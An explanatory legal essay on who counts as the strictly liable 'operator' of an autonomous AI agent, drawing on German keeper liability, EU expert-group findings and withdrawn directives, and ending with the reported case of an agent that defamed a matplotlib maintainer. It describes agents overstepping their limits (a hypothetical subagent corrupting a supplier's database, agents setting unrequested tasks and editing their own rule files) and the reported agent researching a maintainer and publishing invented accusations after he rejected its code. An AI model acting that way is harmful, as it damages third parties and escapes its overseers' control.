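# Who counts as the operator of an AI agent that nobody controls in practice?

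## Background: why the keeper of a dangerous thing pays for its harm

Keeper liability is a rule of tort law, the body of law about compensation for harm that arises outside a contract. It makes the person who keeps a dangerous thing pay for the harm it does, even if they took every reasonable care. The standard cases are cars and animals. The keeper is the person who has the use of the thing and power over it, and is often the owner.

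The rule is a natural starting point for harm done by AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. Some agents run for days, start other agents and give themselves tasks that nobody asked for. When an agent damages somebody's property, the victim needs a person to sue, and the obvious candidate is the agent's equivalent of a car's keeper. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent panel that the European Commission set up in 2018, took roughly this approach in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). It proposed strict liability for the "operator", the person who controls the risk of running a technology and benefits from its use. If no one follows what an agent does, whether anybody fits that description depends a good deal on how much control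 the older rule required.

### Cars

Under section 7 of Germany's *Road Traffic Act*, the keeper of a motor vehicle ("vehicle holder" in the English translation) owes compensation if the vehicle, while in operation, kills or injures someone or damages their property. The victim does not have to show that anyone did something wrong. The keeper is not liable if force majeure, meaning an exceptional event from outside such as an earthquake, caused the harm. The keeper is still liable if a brake fails without warning. "Operation" is broad enough to include loading a car with its engine off, according to *StVG Schema*, a teaching outline from the University of Potsdam.

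Under section 18, the driver also owes compensation, unless the accident was not the driver's fault. The keeper is liable regardless of fault.

German courts treat someone as a car's keeper if they use it for their own account and have the power of disposal that such use requires. Using a car for one's own account means taking the benefit of it and, as a rule, paying its running costs. The power of disposal is the power to decide whether the car goes out, who drives it and when it goes in for repair. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH, applied the same test in 2003 and explained that this power matters because someone who can decide how a car is used is able to avert danger. The court looked at the facts rather than the paperwork, so a keeper need not own the car or have any other particular legal relationship to it.

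The keeper of a car is often not its owner. *StVG Schema* notes that the keeper of a leased car is the customer, not the leasing company that owns it. In a case before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (2020), a husband was the keeper of the car, his wife was driving it when the accident happened, and the bank that had financed it held ownership as security for the loan. Switzerland's highest court, the Bundesgericht, ruled against a man who had sued the liability insurer of the company that owned the car in his accident, because he was himself the keeper at the time. The Swiss court asks at whose cost and risk the car runs and who has actual, immediate disposal over it. The name in the registration document is not decisive. Under this test, someone who borrows a car for a weekend while the lender continues to pay for it does not become its keeper.

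A keeper controls the use of the car as a whole but does not need to control its movements. The husband in the German case was not driving. A keeper who hands the car to someone else stays liable under section 7, and this changes only when someone takes the car without the keeper's knowledge and permission.

The German legislature deliberately left keeper liability under section 7 unchanged when it adapted the Act to automated vehicles, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies reports, but it changed related provisions. Vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour are normally exempt from keeper liability, but in the Act as it stood in July 2021, that exemption no longer covers a vehicle in autonomous operation. The ceilings on compensation are also twice as high for accidents involving the automated functions: 10 million euros instead of 5 million for death and injury, and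 2 million instead of 1 million for property damage. A German keeper can therefore owe money for a manoeuvre that no human performed.

### Animals

An animal is closer to an AI agent than a car is, because an animal moves by itself and nobody can fully predict what it will do. Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes the person who keeps an animal liable if it kills or injures a human being or damages a thing. *Tort claims based on animal attacks in Germany*, a practitioners' note by Cross Channel Lawyers for English-speaking readers, explains that a dog's keeper is liable even if the keeper did nothing wrong and the dog had never attacked anyone before.

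A large exception applies to domestic animals that serve the keeper's profession, livelihood or subsistence. The keeper can avoid liability by showing proper care in supervising the animal, or by showing that the harm would have happened even with such care. A farmer whose cow breaks through a sound fence may therefore owe nothing, while the owner of a pet dog that slips its lead pays in full. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that liability follows benefit, because the farmer earns money from the cow and the dog's owner earns none from the dog. If section 833 were copied for software, a shop's AI purchasing agent would be treated like a working animal, and the shop owner could use careful supervision as a defense. The case would then depend on whether careful supervision was possible at all.

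Under section 834, someone who looks after an animal under a contract, such as a kennel, is also liable for harm it does while in their charge, unless they took proper care. The rule for drivers is similar. The person handling the animal day to day is liable for carelessness, while its keeper, at least if it is a pet, remains liable even without having been careless.

### The reasons for the rule

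A loss stays with the victim unless there is a special reason to move it to someone else, usually that person's carelessness. From the nineteenth century onwards, legislators faced technologies that were useful enough to permit but hurt people even when everyone involved was careful. Railways came first, followed later by motor vehicles, power lines and nuclear plants. Carelessness could not justify moving these losses, and German courts accordingly describe the keeper's liability as the price of being allowed to create a source of danger.

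The case for making the keeper pay rests on benefit and control, which the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies gives as the central reasons behind many strict liability rules. The person held liable benefited from an activity and controlled it, while exposing others to its risk.

According to the benefit argument, it is unfair for a person who enjoys the car to leave strangers to pay for its accidents. On its own, though, this argument would make far too many people liable. The bank in the German case earned interest on the car, and passengers and customers waiting for parcels benefit from it too. Nobody thinks they should all pay for the accident. The keeper differs from them in having control of the car.

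The control argument is mostly about incentives, and it applies even to keepers who have little control. Suppose a trip is worth 5 euros to the keeper but, even with perfect driving, imposes an average of 8 euros of accident costs on other people. If keepers pay only for carelessness, a careful keeper will make the trip, because he pays nothing for the accidents. If he must pay for every accident, he will stay at home, because the expected damages exceed the benefit. Liability for carelessness affects how people drive, while strict liability also affects how much they drive, and a keeper can respond to it as long as he can decide not to set out. A keeper who can also choose a safer car, have the brakes checked and refuse the keys to a bad driver will prevent more accidents than one who can only stay at home. Economists make this point by looking for the "cheapest cost avoider", the person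 who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

Two further reasons for making the keeper pay are practical. The keeper is easy to find. According to *Dealing with motor vehicles in Germany*, guidance from the British government's Insolvency Service, the German vehicle register has the name and address of the car's user, who is not necessarily its owner. A victim who has the number plate therefore has most of what they need to identify a defendant. The keeper is also easy to insure. European Union law makes liability insurance compulsory for motor vehicles, and the ceilings on compensation help insurers to price the risk. Neither reason would justify charging someone unconnected to the harm, but both matter when several people are connected to it and the victim needs one who can be found and can pay.

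For an ordinary car these reasons all lead to the same person, so nobody has to rank them. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies gives the example of a private owner, who had the benefit of the car, decided when, where and how to use and repair it, and was therefore best placed to avoid accidents and buy insurance. Swiss officials have already run into cases where the reasons point to different people. A federal paper, *Haltereigenschaften nach SVG* (2013), gives guidance for cases where one person has economic power over a vehicle and another has physical power over its operation. It cites a legal commentary by Hans Giger, who treats the usual formula more as a list of indications that a court must weigh together than as a definition. If the test already requires weighing for cars, it is unlikely to settle the harder cases about software by itself.

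### Four kinds of liability

Keeper liability is only one way to reach a defendant. Suppose a bakery's delivery van hits a cyclist.

Fault liability, the default in European tort law, is a duty to pay for harm caused by carelessness or intent. If a driver looking at a phone hits a cyclist, the cyclist normally has to prove both what care the driver owed and that the driver failed to take it. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considers both harder to prove with AI systems, because there is no settled view of how a properly functioning system behaves and because the system may change through learning after its release.

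Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not one was careless. The bakery has this duty as keeper of the van. Countries vary widely in how much they use strict liability. Italy and several others have a general clause for dangerous activities, and France has one for things in a person's keeping, whereas German law imposes strict liability for particular dangers. As of 2019, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies found hardly any strict liability in Europe for running computers or software, with narrow exceptions such as some state-run databases. Treating someone as the keeper of an AI agent is therefore mostly a proposal to extend the law.

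The bakery may also have to pay because the driver works for it. This is vicarious liability, a duty to pay for wrongs committed by someone acting for you, such as an employee. Unlike keeper liability, it usually requires a wrong by that other person. In some countries it is enough that the helper acted under the principal's direction and for its benefit. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, the employer avoids liability by showing that it took care in selecting the helper and, where the job calls for it, in managing the work. Austrian law is narrower still and generally makes principals liable only if they use a helper who is unfit or whom they know to be dangerous.

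Finally, if a defect such as bad brakes caused the harm, product liability makes the producer pay without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The European directive of 1985 protects life, health and consumers' property, so a business cannot use it to claim for lost commercial data. A 2024 directive replaces it and expressly counts software as a product, but it too excludes data used for professional purposes.

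These claims can exist side by side. A keeper who has paid the cyclist can try to recover the money from the brake manufacturer, and the keeper's insurer often does so. Naming someone as keeper determines whom the victim can go to first, but it doesn't settle who bears the loss in the end.

### The people around an AI agent

A car has a keeper, a manufacturer, and perhaps a separate driver and owner. An AI agent typically has more people around it because it has several layers. At its centre is an AI model, which takes in text and produces text. A program around the model sends it the goal and a record of what has happened so far, reads the action the model proposes, carries out that action with a tool, adds the result to the record, and then repeats the cycle. If one of the tools can start another agent, called a subagent, the first agent can hand over part of its work to it.

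The principal is the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts, and gains if the agent achieves the principal's purpose. The deployer configures and starts the agent, which includes writing its instructions, connecting its accounts, choosing which tools it may use and perhaps setting a spending limit. In a small business, one person is often both. In a larger one, the principal may be the company and the deployer an outside contractor.

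They rely on three suppliers. The maker of the agent software writes the program around the model, including the rules on when the agent pauses for approval and whether it may start subagents. The model provider trains the AI model and supplies it, often over the internet, in which case every step of the agent's work sends a request to the provider's computers. A deployer can instead download a published model and run it without further contact with its developer. The host is the firm whose computers or platform the agent runs on. It sells processing power and storage and may know nothing about what its customers' programs are for.

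### A purchasing agent and a supplier's database

The owner of a small shop wants to spend less time on ordering. She rents computers from a hosting company, installs agent software from one firm, connects it to a model from another and gives it the login that a supplier issues to its trade customers. She tells the agent to keep stock cheap, starts it and goes back to the shop, so she is both principal and deployer.

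The agent compares prices and places orders. It also starts subagents to do parts of the work, and these keep running alongside it. Three weeks later, one subagent corrupts the supplier's database, and the supplier loses $100,000. The shop owner never asked anyone to touch the database, and she does not know this subagent exists until the supplier calls.

If she had sent a van to the supplier's yard and it had rolled into the wall, a German court would readily hold her liable as the van's keeper. The database is a harder case. The first difficulty is that keeper liability for cars and animals covers injury to people and damage to things, and the German Civil Code defines a thing as a physical object. This difficulty arises regardless of who controlled the agent. Austrian law has no such restriction. Some courts get around the problem by treating damage to data as damage to the disk that holds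 it, which helps a supplier that keeps records on its own machines much more than one that rents storage elsewhere.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies did not want to treat data simply as property, because people constantly access and alter data that others control, and a broad rule would expose nearly everyone to claims. It recommended liability for damaged data only where a contract provides for it, where the damage interferes with a property right in the storage medium or a similar protected interest, where someone broke a criminal law or another rule meant to prevent such damage, or where someone intended the harm. The supplier trades with the shop and has its own servers, so it has a fair chance on one of the first two grounds. In the example, we assume that it succeeds and can recover the $100,000 if it can name the person who owes it.

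## Applying the test of benefit and control to an AI agent

The shop owner looks like a keeper under the German courts' test for cars, because she benefits from the agent, pays its running costs and decided to run it. But she has much less power over its use than a car's keeper, because the agent chooses its own next steps and the firm that supplies the model may be able to suddenly change the agent's behaviour. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had this kind of split between benefit and control in mind when it stopped using the word "keeper".

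### From keeper to operator

The group discussed at length whether strict liability for new technologies should fall on the owner, user or keeper, or on the producer. The case for the producer came mainly from self-driving cars. Human error used to cause the vast majority of road accidents, but malfunctions will cause most future ones, and the producer can prevent those most cheaply. The case for the keeper was that he still decides when, where and for what purpose the car drives, and benefits directly from its use.

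The experts found the old categories unhelpful and chose "operator" as a more neutral and flexible term. Under finding 10, an operator is a person who both controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from running it.

The new term also covers companies that work in the background and never have the technology at their disposal. A frontend operator is the person who primarily decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential, ongoing support. In the group's example, the owner of a self-driving car is its frontend operator because the owner decides whether to take it shopping or on a business trip. The backend operator is the company that supplies navigation from its servers, updates the driving software using data from the whole fleet, and decides when the car needs maintenance. A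 firm that sells rides in its own driverless fleet can be both.

If there are two operators, finding 11 puts strict liability on the one with more control over the risks of the operation. The group expected that this would very often be the frontend operator. But it thought the backend operator would keep so much continuous control over some technologies that holding that company liable made more sense, even though individual buyers owned the product.

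Benefit plays no part in choosing between two operators, although it is half of the definition. According to the group, backend operators do benefit, because they may profit from the data, charge fees that rise with use, or have set a one-off price that reflects expected use. But benefit is often very hard to quantify, so a rule that relied on it would leave people unsure who was liable.

Benefit is hard to measure in the shop example. Suppose the agent saves the owner $500 a month on stock and she pays the model provider $80 a month for it. Her benefit depends on what she would have paid for the same goods without the agent, which nobody knows, and on what her free evenings are worth. The provider's benefit is the $80 minus the cost of computing, plus whatever it gains from data about the agent's work. In a month of bad bargains, the provider might benefit more than the owner, and liability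 would shift to it for reasons unrelated to the accident. Control is also hard to measure, but unlike benefit, it is related to who could have prevented the harm.

### Degrees of control

The group called control "a variable concept" that ranges from merely activating a technology, which already exposes other people to its risks, to determining its output or result, for example by entering a vehicle's destination or defining a robot's next tasks. Other steps that affect the details of the operation, from start to stop, fall in between.

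Control in this sense can be very slight. Anyone who starts an agent has some, whatever the agent does afterwards, much as a car's keeper does when someone else is driving.

The high end of the scale is harder to apply to agents. A destination determines where a car ends up. "Keep stock cheap" also specifies a result, but it leaves open what the agent will do next. While pursuing a broader goal, an agent may set itself tasks that nobody asked for. The group gave defining the next tasks as an example of strong human control, but here the agent defines them. This moves the person who started the agent towards the low end of the scale, and nobody else necessarily gains the control she lacks.

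The group conceded part of this, writing that the more sophisticated and autonomous a system is, the less anyone actually controls the details of its operation. It added that defining and influencing the algorithms, for example through continuous updates, may then have a greater impact than just starting the system. This suggests that as the user's control shrinks, the supplier's becomes more important.

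That is plausible for self-driving cars. A car does one job, and an update that makes it brake earlier changes what every car in the fleet does in the situations that cause accidents. By contrast, an update to a general-purpose AI model may make agents more careful with other people's data on average, across a huge variety of uses that the provider did not plan. This gives the provider real influence over how often accidents happen, but it still has not decided that an agent will work on a particular supplier's database.

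The rule for choosing between two operators only compares their shares of control, so its result can hide how little control either has. Suppose control could be measured, and a car's frontend and backend operators had 60 and 40 percent of it, while an agent's two operators had 3 and 2 percent and nobody had the rest. The rule picks the operator with the larger share in both cases. The operator it picks for the car can do a great deal to prevent accidents. The one it picks for the agent is liable because of a small difference that a court would struggle to establish, and may be able to do little beyond deciding whether to run the agent at all. That decision still matters, as it did for the keeper who could only stay at home, but it doesn't show that the operator was in charge of the agent.

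Several countries' traffic laws presuppose a driver or release the defendant if the accident was unavoidable. In Finding 12, the group thought such rules might need to change because they reflect continuous human control, while the "driver" of a highly automated car is more like a passenger. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, because strict liability would fail in most of the cases it was meant for if operators could escape it by showing that the agent had acted on its own.

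### The shop owner, the host and the model provider

An operator can be strictly liable only if the technology is dangerous enough. Finding 9 recommends strict liability for technologies that may typically cause significant harm, for example when operated in non-private environments. The group was thinking mainly of things that move in public spaces with a certain weight and speed, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots. It gave the example of a transport robot that leaves a factory and runs into a passer-by. It did not think smart home appliances would normally qualify. It also doubted the case for stationary surgical or industrial robots, because they endanger few people, who are already protected by contracts or workers' compensation.

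Under the 2019 proposal as written, the shop owner would probably not face strict liability, because a purchasing agent has no weight or speed. She would have duties of care, including a duty to monitor the agent, and might be liable for harm it causes, roughly as an employer is for harm caused by a helper. But the group said its list of moving machines held "for the time being", and its underlying reason was that people exposed to similar dangers deserve similar protection. An agent with logins to many firms' systems can do significant damage without moving. So suppose a legislature extended strict liability to such agents.

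**The shop owner** is the party that the test most clearly makes an operator. She benefits if stock gets cheaper. She activated the agent, set its goal, gave it the supplier's login and let it run for three weeks. The definition requires control of the risk of the operation, and activating the agent counts as some control, so she is an operator even though she never heard of the subagent. She is also the frontend operator because she primarily decided on the agent's use.

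**The host** is probably not an operator. It benefits because it earns money for as long as the agent runs, and its support is essential because the agent cannot run without its computers. But a backend operator must also continuously define the technology's features, and a company that only rents out processing power does not. This is less certain if the host sells a platform on which customers assemble agents from options it provides. A host that decides which tools agents may use, when they must ask for approval and how many subagents they may start is defining features, and may leave its customers little to define.

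The model provider is the difficult case. If it supplies the model over the internet, it takes part in every step of the agent's work, and its revenue usually grows with each step. If it also revises the model from time to time, it continuously defines the agent's most important feature. Such a provider is a good candidate for backend operator. If the shop owner has chosen a version that the provider has promised not to change, it is debatable whether the provider still defines that feature continuously. If she downloaded a published model and runs it on rented machines, the model's developer provides no ongoing support and is not a backend operator.

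Oddly, the shop owner's liability can depend on whether she downloads the model or rents it. She may be the only operator if she downloads it, but she might owe nothing if she rents it, because the provider has more control. Yet she understands the agent equally poorly in both cases, and the same model might make the same mistake.

The test is least clear about whether the provider of a rented model has more control than the shop owner. The owner decided that there would be an agent, what it was for, which systems it could enter and how long it would run. The provider shaped how the model interprets instructions, whether it tends to stop when something goes wrong, and how readily it alters records without being told to. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies gave no common unit for comparing these kinds of control. A court might look at the accident itself. The owner's choices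 would look more important if the login came with permission to delete records, which a purchasing job does not need, while the provider's would if an update a week earlier had made the model reckless. But then the supplier would not know whom to sue until someone had found out what went wrong. A court could avoid that problem by comparing control over the agent in general, but it would still have to weigh the choice of a login against the training of a model.

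The maker of the agent software is a second candidate for backend operator if it updates the program remotely and decides when agents must pause for approval. The group saw that cars could also have more than one candidate, and wanted the legislature to decide in advance which one counts as the operator. For highly automated vehicles, it suggested holding liable the provider that runs the system and enters the vehicle in the national register. Where several companies act as backend operators, it suggested designating one of them for each vehicle.

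### Wagner's objection

In *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022), Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, argues that it is a mistake to tighten liability for users. The driver of a conventional car determines its speed and direction, but in an autonomous car he becomes a passenger, and bus passengers are not liable for the bus's accidents. The manufacturer programmed the system and usually continues to influence it through updates, so Wagner thinks liability should give the manufacturer a reason to make it safer. In his view, someone who cannot avoid harm by taking more precautions should not be strictly liable for it. Users would remain liable for carelessness, and under any strict liability rules that already apply to them, such as those for car keepers.

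Few people dispute that autonomous systems shift control from users towards producers. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) also describes this shift, and the expert group largely conceded it. People disagree about whether users keep enough control to justify making them pay.

The first reply, which the group gave for keepers, is that the user still decides when, where and why the system runs. Wagner accepts that an owner can reduce accidents by using an autonomous car less, but thinks prices can address this. A manufacturer that has to pay for accidents can charge customers based on how intensively they use the product, as motor insurers already do.

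Wagner's answer works better for AI agents than for cars in one respect, because model providers commonly charge by the amount of text their models process and so already meter use. But these charges don't reflect risk. An agent that spends an hour comparing prices may cost the same as one that spends an hour inside a supplier's database with permission to delete things. The shop owner chose how much access to give the agent when she handed over the login, and a uniform price gives her no reason to give it less. A provider could charge more for risky uses, but it would have to recognise them first. Wagner's answer therefore deals fairly well with how much people use a system, but less well with where they use it and what for.

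The bus comparison also fits some users better than others. A passenger does not choose the bus, its route or the places it may enter, but the shop owner chose the equivalents of all three. In an earlier post, *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), Wagner wrote that fault liability for users seems fully adequate as long as manufacturers sell autonomous systems as bundles of hardware and software protected against user interference. A finished purchasing agent that a shopkeeper subscribes to, with tools and limits she cannot change, is close to that description. The shop owner in the example put hers together from one firm's software, another firm's model and her own login, so the objection is much weaker in her case.

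The second reply, from the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, is that strictly liable producers would pass the cost of insurance on to owners through prices anyway. This suggests that Wagner's rule would spare users less than it first appears to. But it is a weak reason for suing users, because if they bear the cost under either rule, the choice should depend on who will do more to prevent accidents. The reply also doesn't apply to a developer that publishes a model for free, since it has no customers to pass the cost on to.

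The two positions are close. The group would hold the backend operator liable when it has most of the control, and Wagner regards a backend operator as more or less the same as a manufacturer that keeps supplying data and services. They differ when an accident happens without a careless user or a defective product. The group would then make one of the operators pay if the technology is dangerous enough to qualify for strict liability, whereas under Wagner's approach the supplier may well have to bear the $100,000 itself.

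### Which kinds of harm count

Knowing for certain who the operator is will not help a victim whose loss is not covered by strict liability. Strict liability typically covers physical harm to people or property, but not pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. Delivery robots mostly cause physical harm, but AI agents handle information and money, and much of the harm they cause is not covered.

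The shop's agent could hurt the supplier in several ways. A subagent might corrupt the database, as in the example. The agent might place large orders and cancel them after the supplier has turned other customers away. Or it might tell other shops that the supplier sells counterfeit goods. Only the corrupted database resembles damage to a thing, and even there the law in many countries is uncertain.

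In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst argues that safety risks should include damage to data and to the functioning of other digital systems, alongside death, injury and property damage. If faulty software erases important customer data from a cloud service, this should have the same legal effect as destroying a hard disk or a cabinet of paper files, because the owner has lost the same thing. The same applies if a tax program makes the victim's customer management program collapse. Wendehorst considers it completely outdated to distinguish between data on a medium the victim owns and data stored elsewhere.

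This seems right, at least for a case like the supplier's. The supplier would have had the same customers, the same orders and the same cost of restoring its records if it had rented storage instead of buying servers, and the shop owner's agent would have been just as dangerous. But Wendehorst does not say that the law should automatically treat all data like tangible property, which would raise the expert group's worry about exposing nearly everyone to claims.

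The supplier's losses from the cancelled orders are harder to recover because they are purely economic. Wendehorst explains that, outside contracts, most legal systems compensate such losses only if there is an additional element, such as fraud or other illegal or socially unacceptable conduct. Without this limit, businesses would be liable for ordinary competition. A shop could sue, for example, because a rival's purchasing agent bought the last cheap pallet of coffee. The supplier would therefore have to rely on its contract with the shop or show that the agent's conduct would have been wrongful for a person.

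Damage to reputation is likewise left to other rules, such as those protecting personality rights, because strict liability is now almost entirely limited to physical risks. Vicarious liability could cover more kinds of harm. If the law treated an agent like a human helper, as Wendehorst suggests it might, the principal could be liable for any kind of harm the helper would have been liable for. A legislature that wanted strict liability for agents would therefore have to decide both who the operator is and which kinds of harm the operator is liable for. Extending strict liability to damage to data is much easier to defend than extending it to every financial loss.

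### The 2020 draft regulation and the withdrawn directive

In its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (20 October 2020), the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation on the liability of operators, because Parliament cannot normally introduce European legislation itself. It attached a complete draft, which adopted the terms frontend and backend operator and compared the operator's control to that of a car's owner.

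Parliament defined control even more broadly than the expert group had, to include any action that influences the operation of an AI system and thus how much it exposes others to risk. A definition this broad makes it likely that there will be several operators. Parliament made them all jointly and severally liable, so the victim can demand the whole sum from any of them. The operators would then divide the cost according to how much control each had over the risk.

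Suppose a court put the shop owner's share at 40 percent and the model provider's at 60. The supplier could collect all $100,000 from the shop owner, who could then recover $60,000 from the provider. If the provider could not pay, the shop owner would bear that $60,000 as well. The supplier would be considerably better off, because it would no longer lose a case by suing the operator with slightly less control. The operators would still argue over percentages, but with each other and after the supplier had been paid.

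If a backend operator also counted as a producer under the 1985 product liability directive, that directive was to apply instead of the new regulation. The directive does not cover a business's lost data. According to Wagner, lawyers disagreed about whether it would have excluded claims under the regulation or merely taken precedence over them. If it excluded them, the supplier might have had a claim against the shop owner alone.

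The draft applied strict liability only to high-risk systems, meaning those with a significant potential to cause harm at random and beyond what people can reasonably expect. An annex was to list all of these systems, and the Commission was to review it at least every six months, but Parliament left the list blank. The draft would have required operators of listed systems to carry liability insurance, and would have capped compensation at 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for property damage.

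For every other system, the draft presumed that the operator was at fault. The shop owner could have avoided liability by proving that she had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. Neither she nor the operator of a high-risk system could have avoided it by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Parliament thus accepted that an operator might not control what a system does, but did not treat this as an excuse.

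The draft also covered more kinds of harm than Wendehorst did. It included "significant immaterial harm" that led to a verifiable economic loss, whether the system acted physically or virtually. An explanatory passage described this harm as an impairment of the victim's "personal interests", which fits a person with a damaged reputation better than a company that has lost orders.

The Commission did not take up the idea. In September 2022 it instead proposed a revised product liability directive and an AI Liability Directive. Wagner welcomed the shift from operators to producers "emphatically and without reservations". The AI Liability Directive would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality and let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an account of the proposal's progress. It left the grounds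 of liability to national law on fault. The directive might have made it easier for the supplier to prove a case against the shop owner, but it would not have clarified who counted as the operator.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw even this modest proposal, and in May the Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary. In July, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommended nearly the opposite: strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025. The Commission withdrew the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, according to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), a blog post from the European Association of Private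 International Law. The Commission said it would consider whether to present another proposal or try a different approach.

A year later, Jahangir (2026) reported in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent accidents with AI agents had intensified the debate over who is responsible, including for harm during testing, before a product reaches the market. Testing is one of the easier cases for the operator test, since a developer that runs its own agent is both frontend and backend operator. After lawmakers called for the directive's revival, the Commission defended the withdrawal, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Later in October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament was split over whether to bring such rules back. For now, a supplier with no contract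 claim still depends on national law, which in most of Europe usually means proving that the shop owner was careless.

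## Tracing who started the agent, who pays for it and who can stop it

A supplier who has to prove that a shop owner was careless must first find out that a shop owner was involved. An investigator can usually trace a car's owner through its number plate. AI agents have no equivalent, so the investigator has to piece the answer together from records that several firms keep for their own purposes.

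### The facts and the records

The table lists what to look for, from the agent's launch to its shutdown.

| Fact to establish | Record that shows it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Who launched the agent | Start-up entries in the agent software's log; the order for the rented computer | Deployer; host |
| Whose credentials and payment account it uses | Access logs and account details; invoices for the model and the computers | The firm that issued the login; model provider, host and bank |
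| Where it runs | The network address in the access log; the customer file behind that address | The damaged firm; host or internet provider |
| Who wrote its standing instructions | The instruction files and their edit history | Deployer |
| Who receives its output | Mailboxes, chat channels and delivery addresses | Deployer; the firms that deliver the messages or goods |
| Who can revoke its access | The list of administrators for each account | Every firm that issued a login; host; model provider |

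A victim rarely learns these facts in that order. The supplier in our example first checks its access log and finds that whoever corrupted the database used the login it had issued to the shop. Its customer file has the shop's name and address, and it may learn the rest with a phone call. Tracing is this easy because the supplier lets nobody in without an account.

But a login identifies an account, not the person or program using it. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) imagines a procurement assistant that a team launches in a hurry on an existing account with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that broke the company's rules and altered bank details for suppliers. The company never named anyone as responsible for the agent, and the evidence is scattered across chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs. An outsider would know which company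 to sue, but the company might struggle to work out who had set up the agent and what authority it had. Similarly, the shop's log entry would look the same whether the main agent, a subagent, an employee or a thief had used the login.

Tracing payments is often a better way to find a legal name, because banks have to check who their customers are. Who pays is also directly relevant to the keeper test, since German courts ask who pays a car's running costs. Where the output goes is evidence of who benefits. If the cheap stock is delivered to the shop, the shop is very likely the principal, regardless of whose name is on the computer rental.

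The standing instructions are harder to interpret. OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, keeps them in plain text files, including SOUL.md, which contains the rules for the agent's behaviour. According to *Agents Unleashed*, both the user and the agent can edit these files. An investigator who finds a reckless instruction also needs the edit history, because the agent may have written that line.

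Of these facts, the power to revoke access comes closest to control, but several parties usually have some of it. The supplier can cancel the login, the model provider can block the shop's account, and the host can switch off the machine. The shop owner can stop the program and cancel all three contracts. The three firms have little reason to act until somebody complains, and being able to cut off a customer does not make them operators.

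Good logs can still leave out who authorised what. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began offering full transcripts of sessions that its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on a programmer's own machine. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) points out that these logs cannot confirm whether anyone properly granted the agent its access. A similar log from the shop might show a subagent opening the database, but not whether the owner meant to give it that permission.

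### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun harmed Scott Shambaugh, who had never given it a login or had any dealings with its owner. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Much of what anyone knows about the agent comes from his four blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and its sequels.

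The agent ran on OpenClaw and worked through an account on GitHub, a platform where programmers share and review code. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026) dates the GitHub account to 31 January. About ten days later, the agent submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib. Shambaugh closed the submission because the project requires a human who understands each change and had set this task aside for beginners. He had spent more time describing the task for them than he would have needed to do it himself.

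The agent then researched him, including by searching the internet for personal information, and published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. In the first of the four posts, of which Longterm Wiki keeps a copy, Shambaugh says the agent accused him of hypocrisy based on his past code contributions, speculated that he felt threatened and insecure, accused him of prejudice, and presented invented details as fact. The agent replied to the closed request with a link to the attack, as Willison (2026) noted at the time. It later published an apology but left the original post up. Roughly a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

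Nobody claimed the agent at first. Shambaugh asked for help with its activity data, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract it from GitHub. The third post, on The Shamblog, reports that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but a person could still have started the session with orders to hit back at anyone who got in the way. He learned little from plotting the activity by time of day, because the agent was often replying to other people, and the pattern seemed to reflect when American users were awake.

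The agent's own statements didn't help identify its operator either. In one comment it mentioned guidance from its operator, but it also wrote that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight. He asked people running OpenClaw to check whether the agent was theirs. The owner could prove it anonymously by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

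### What the operator described

The operator wrote in anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the operator's data. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

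The fourth post, on The Shamblog, quotes the operator's account of their supervision. They had told the agent to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and submit the changes. They also told it to set its own reminders to check for replies, and to blog about its work so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. Their messages were mostly one-line questions such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, they usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack they told it to "act more professional". They denied ordering the attack post or reading it before it appeared, although one line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently with a "not" missing. They did not explain why they had kept the agent running for six more days.

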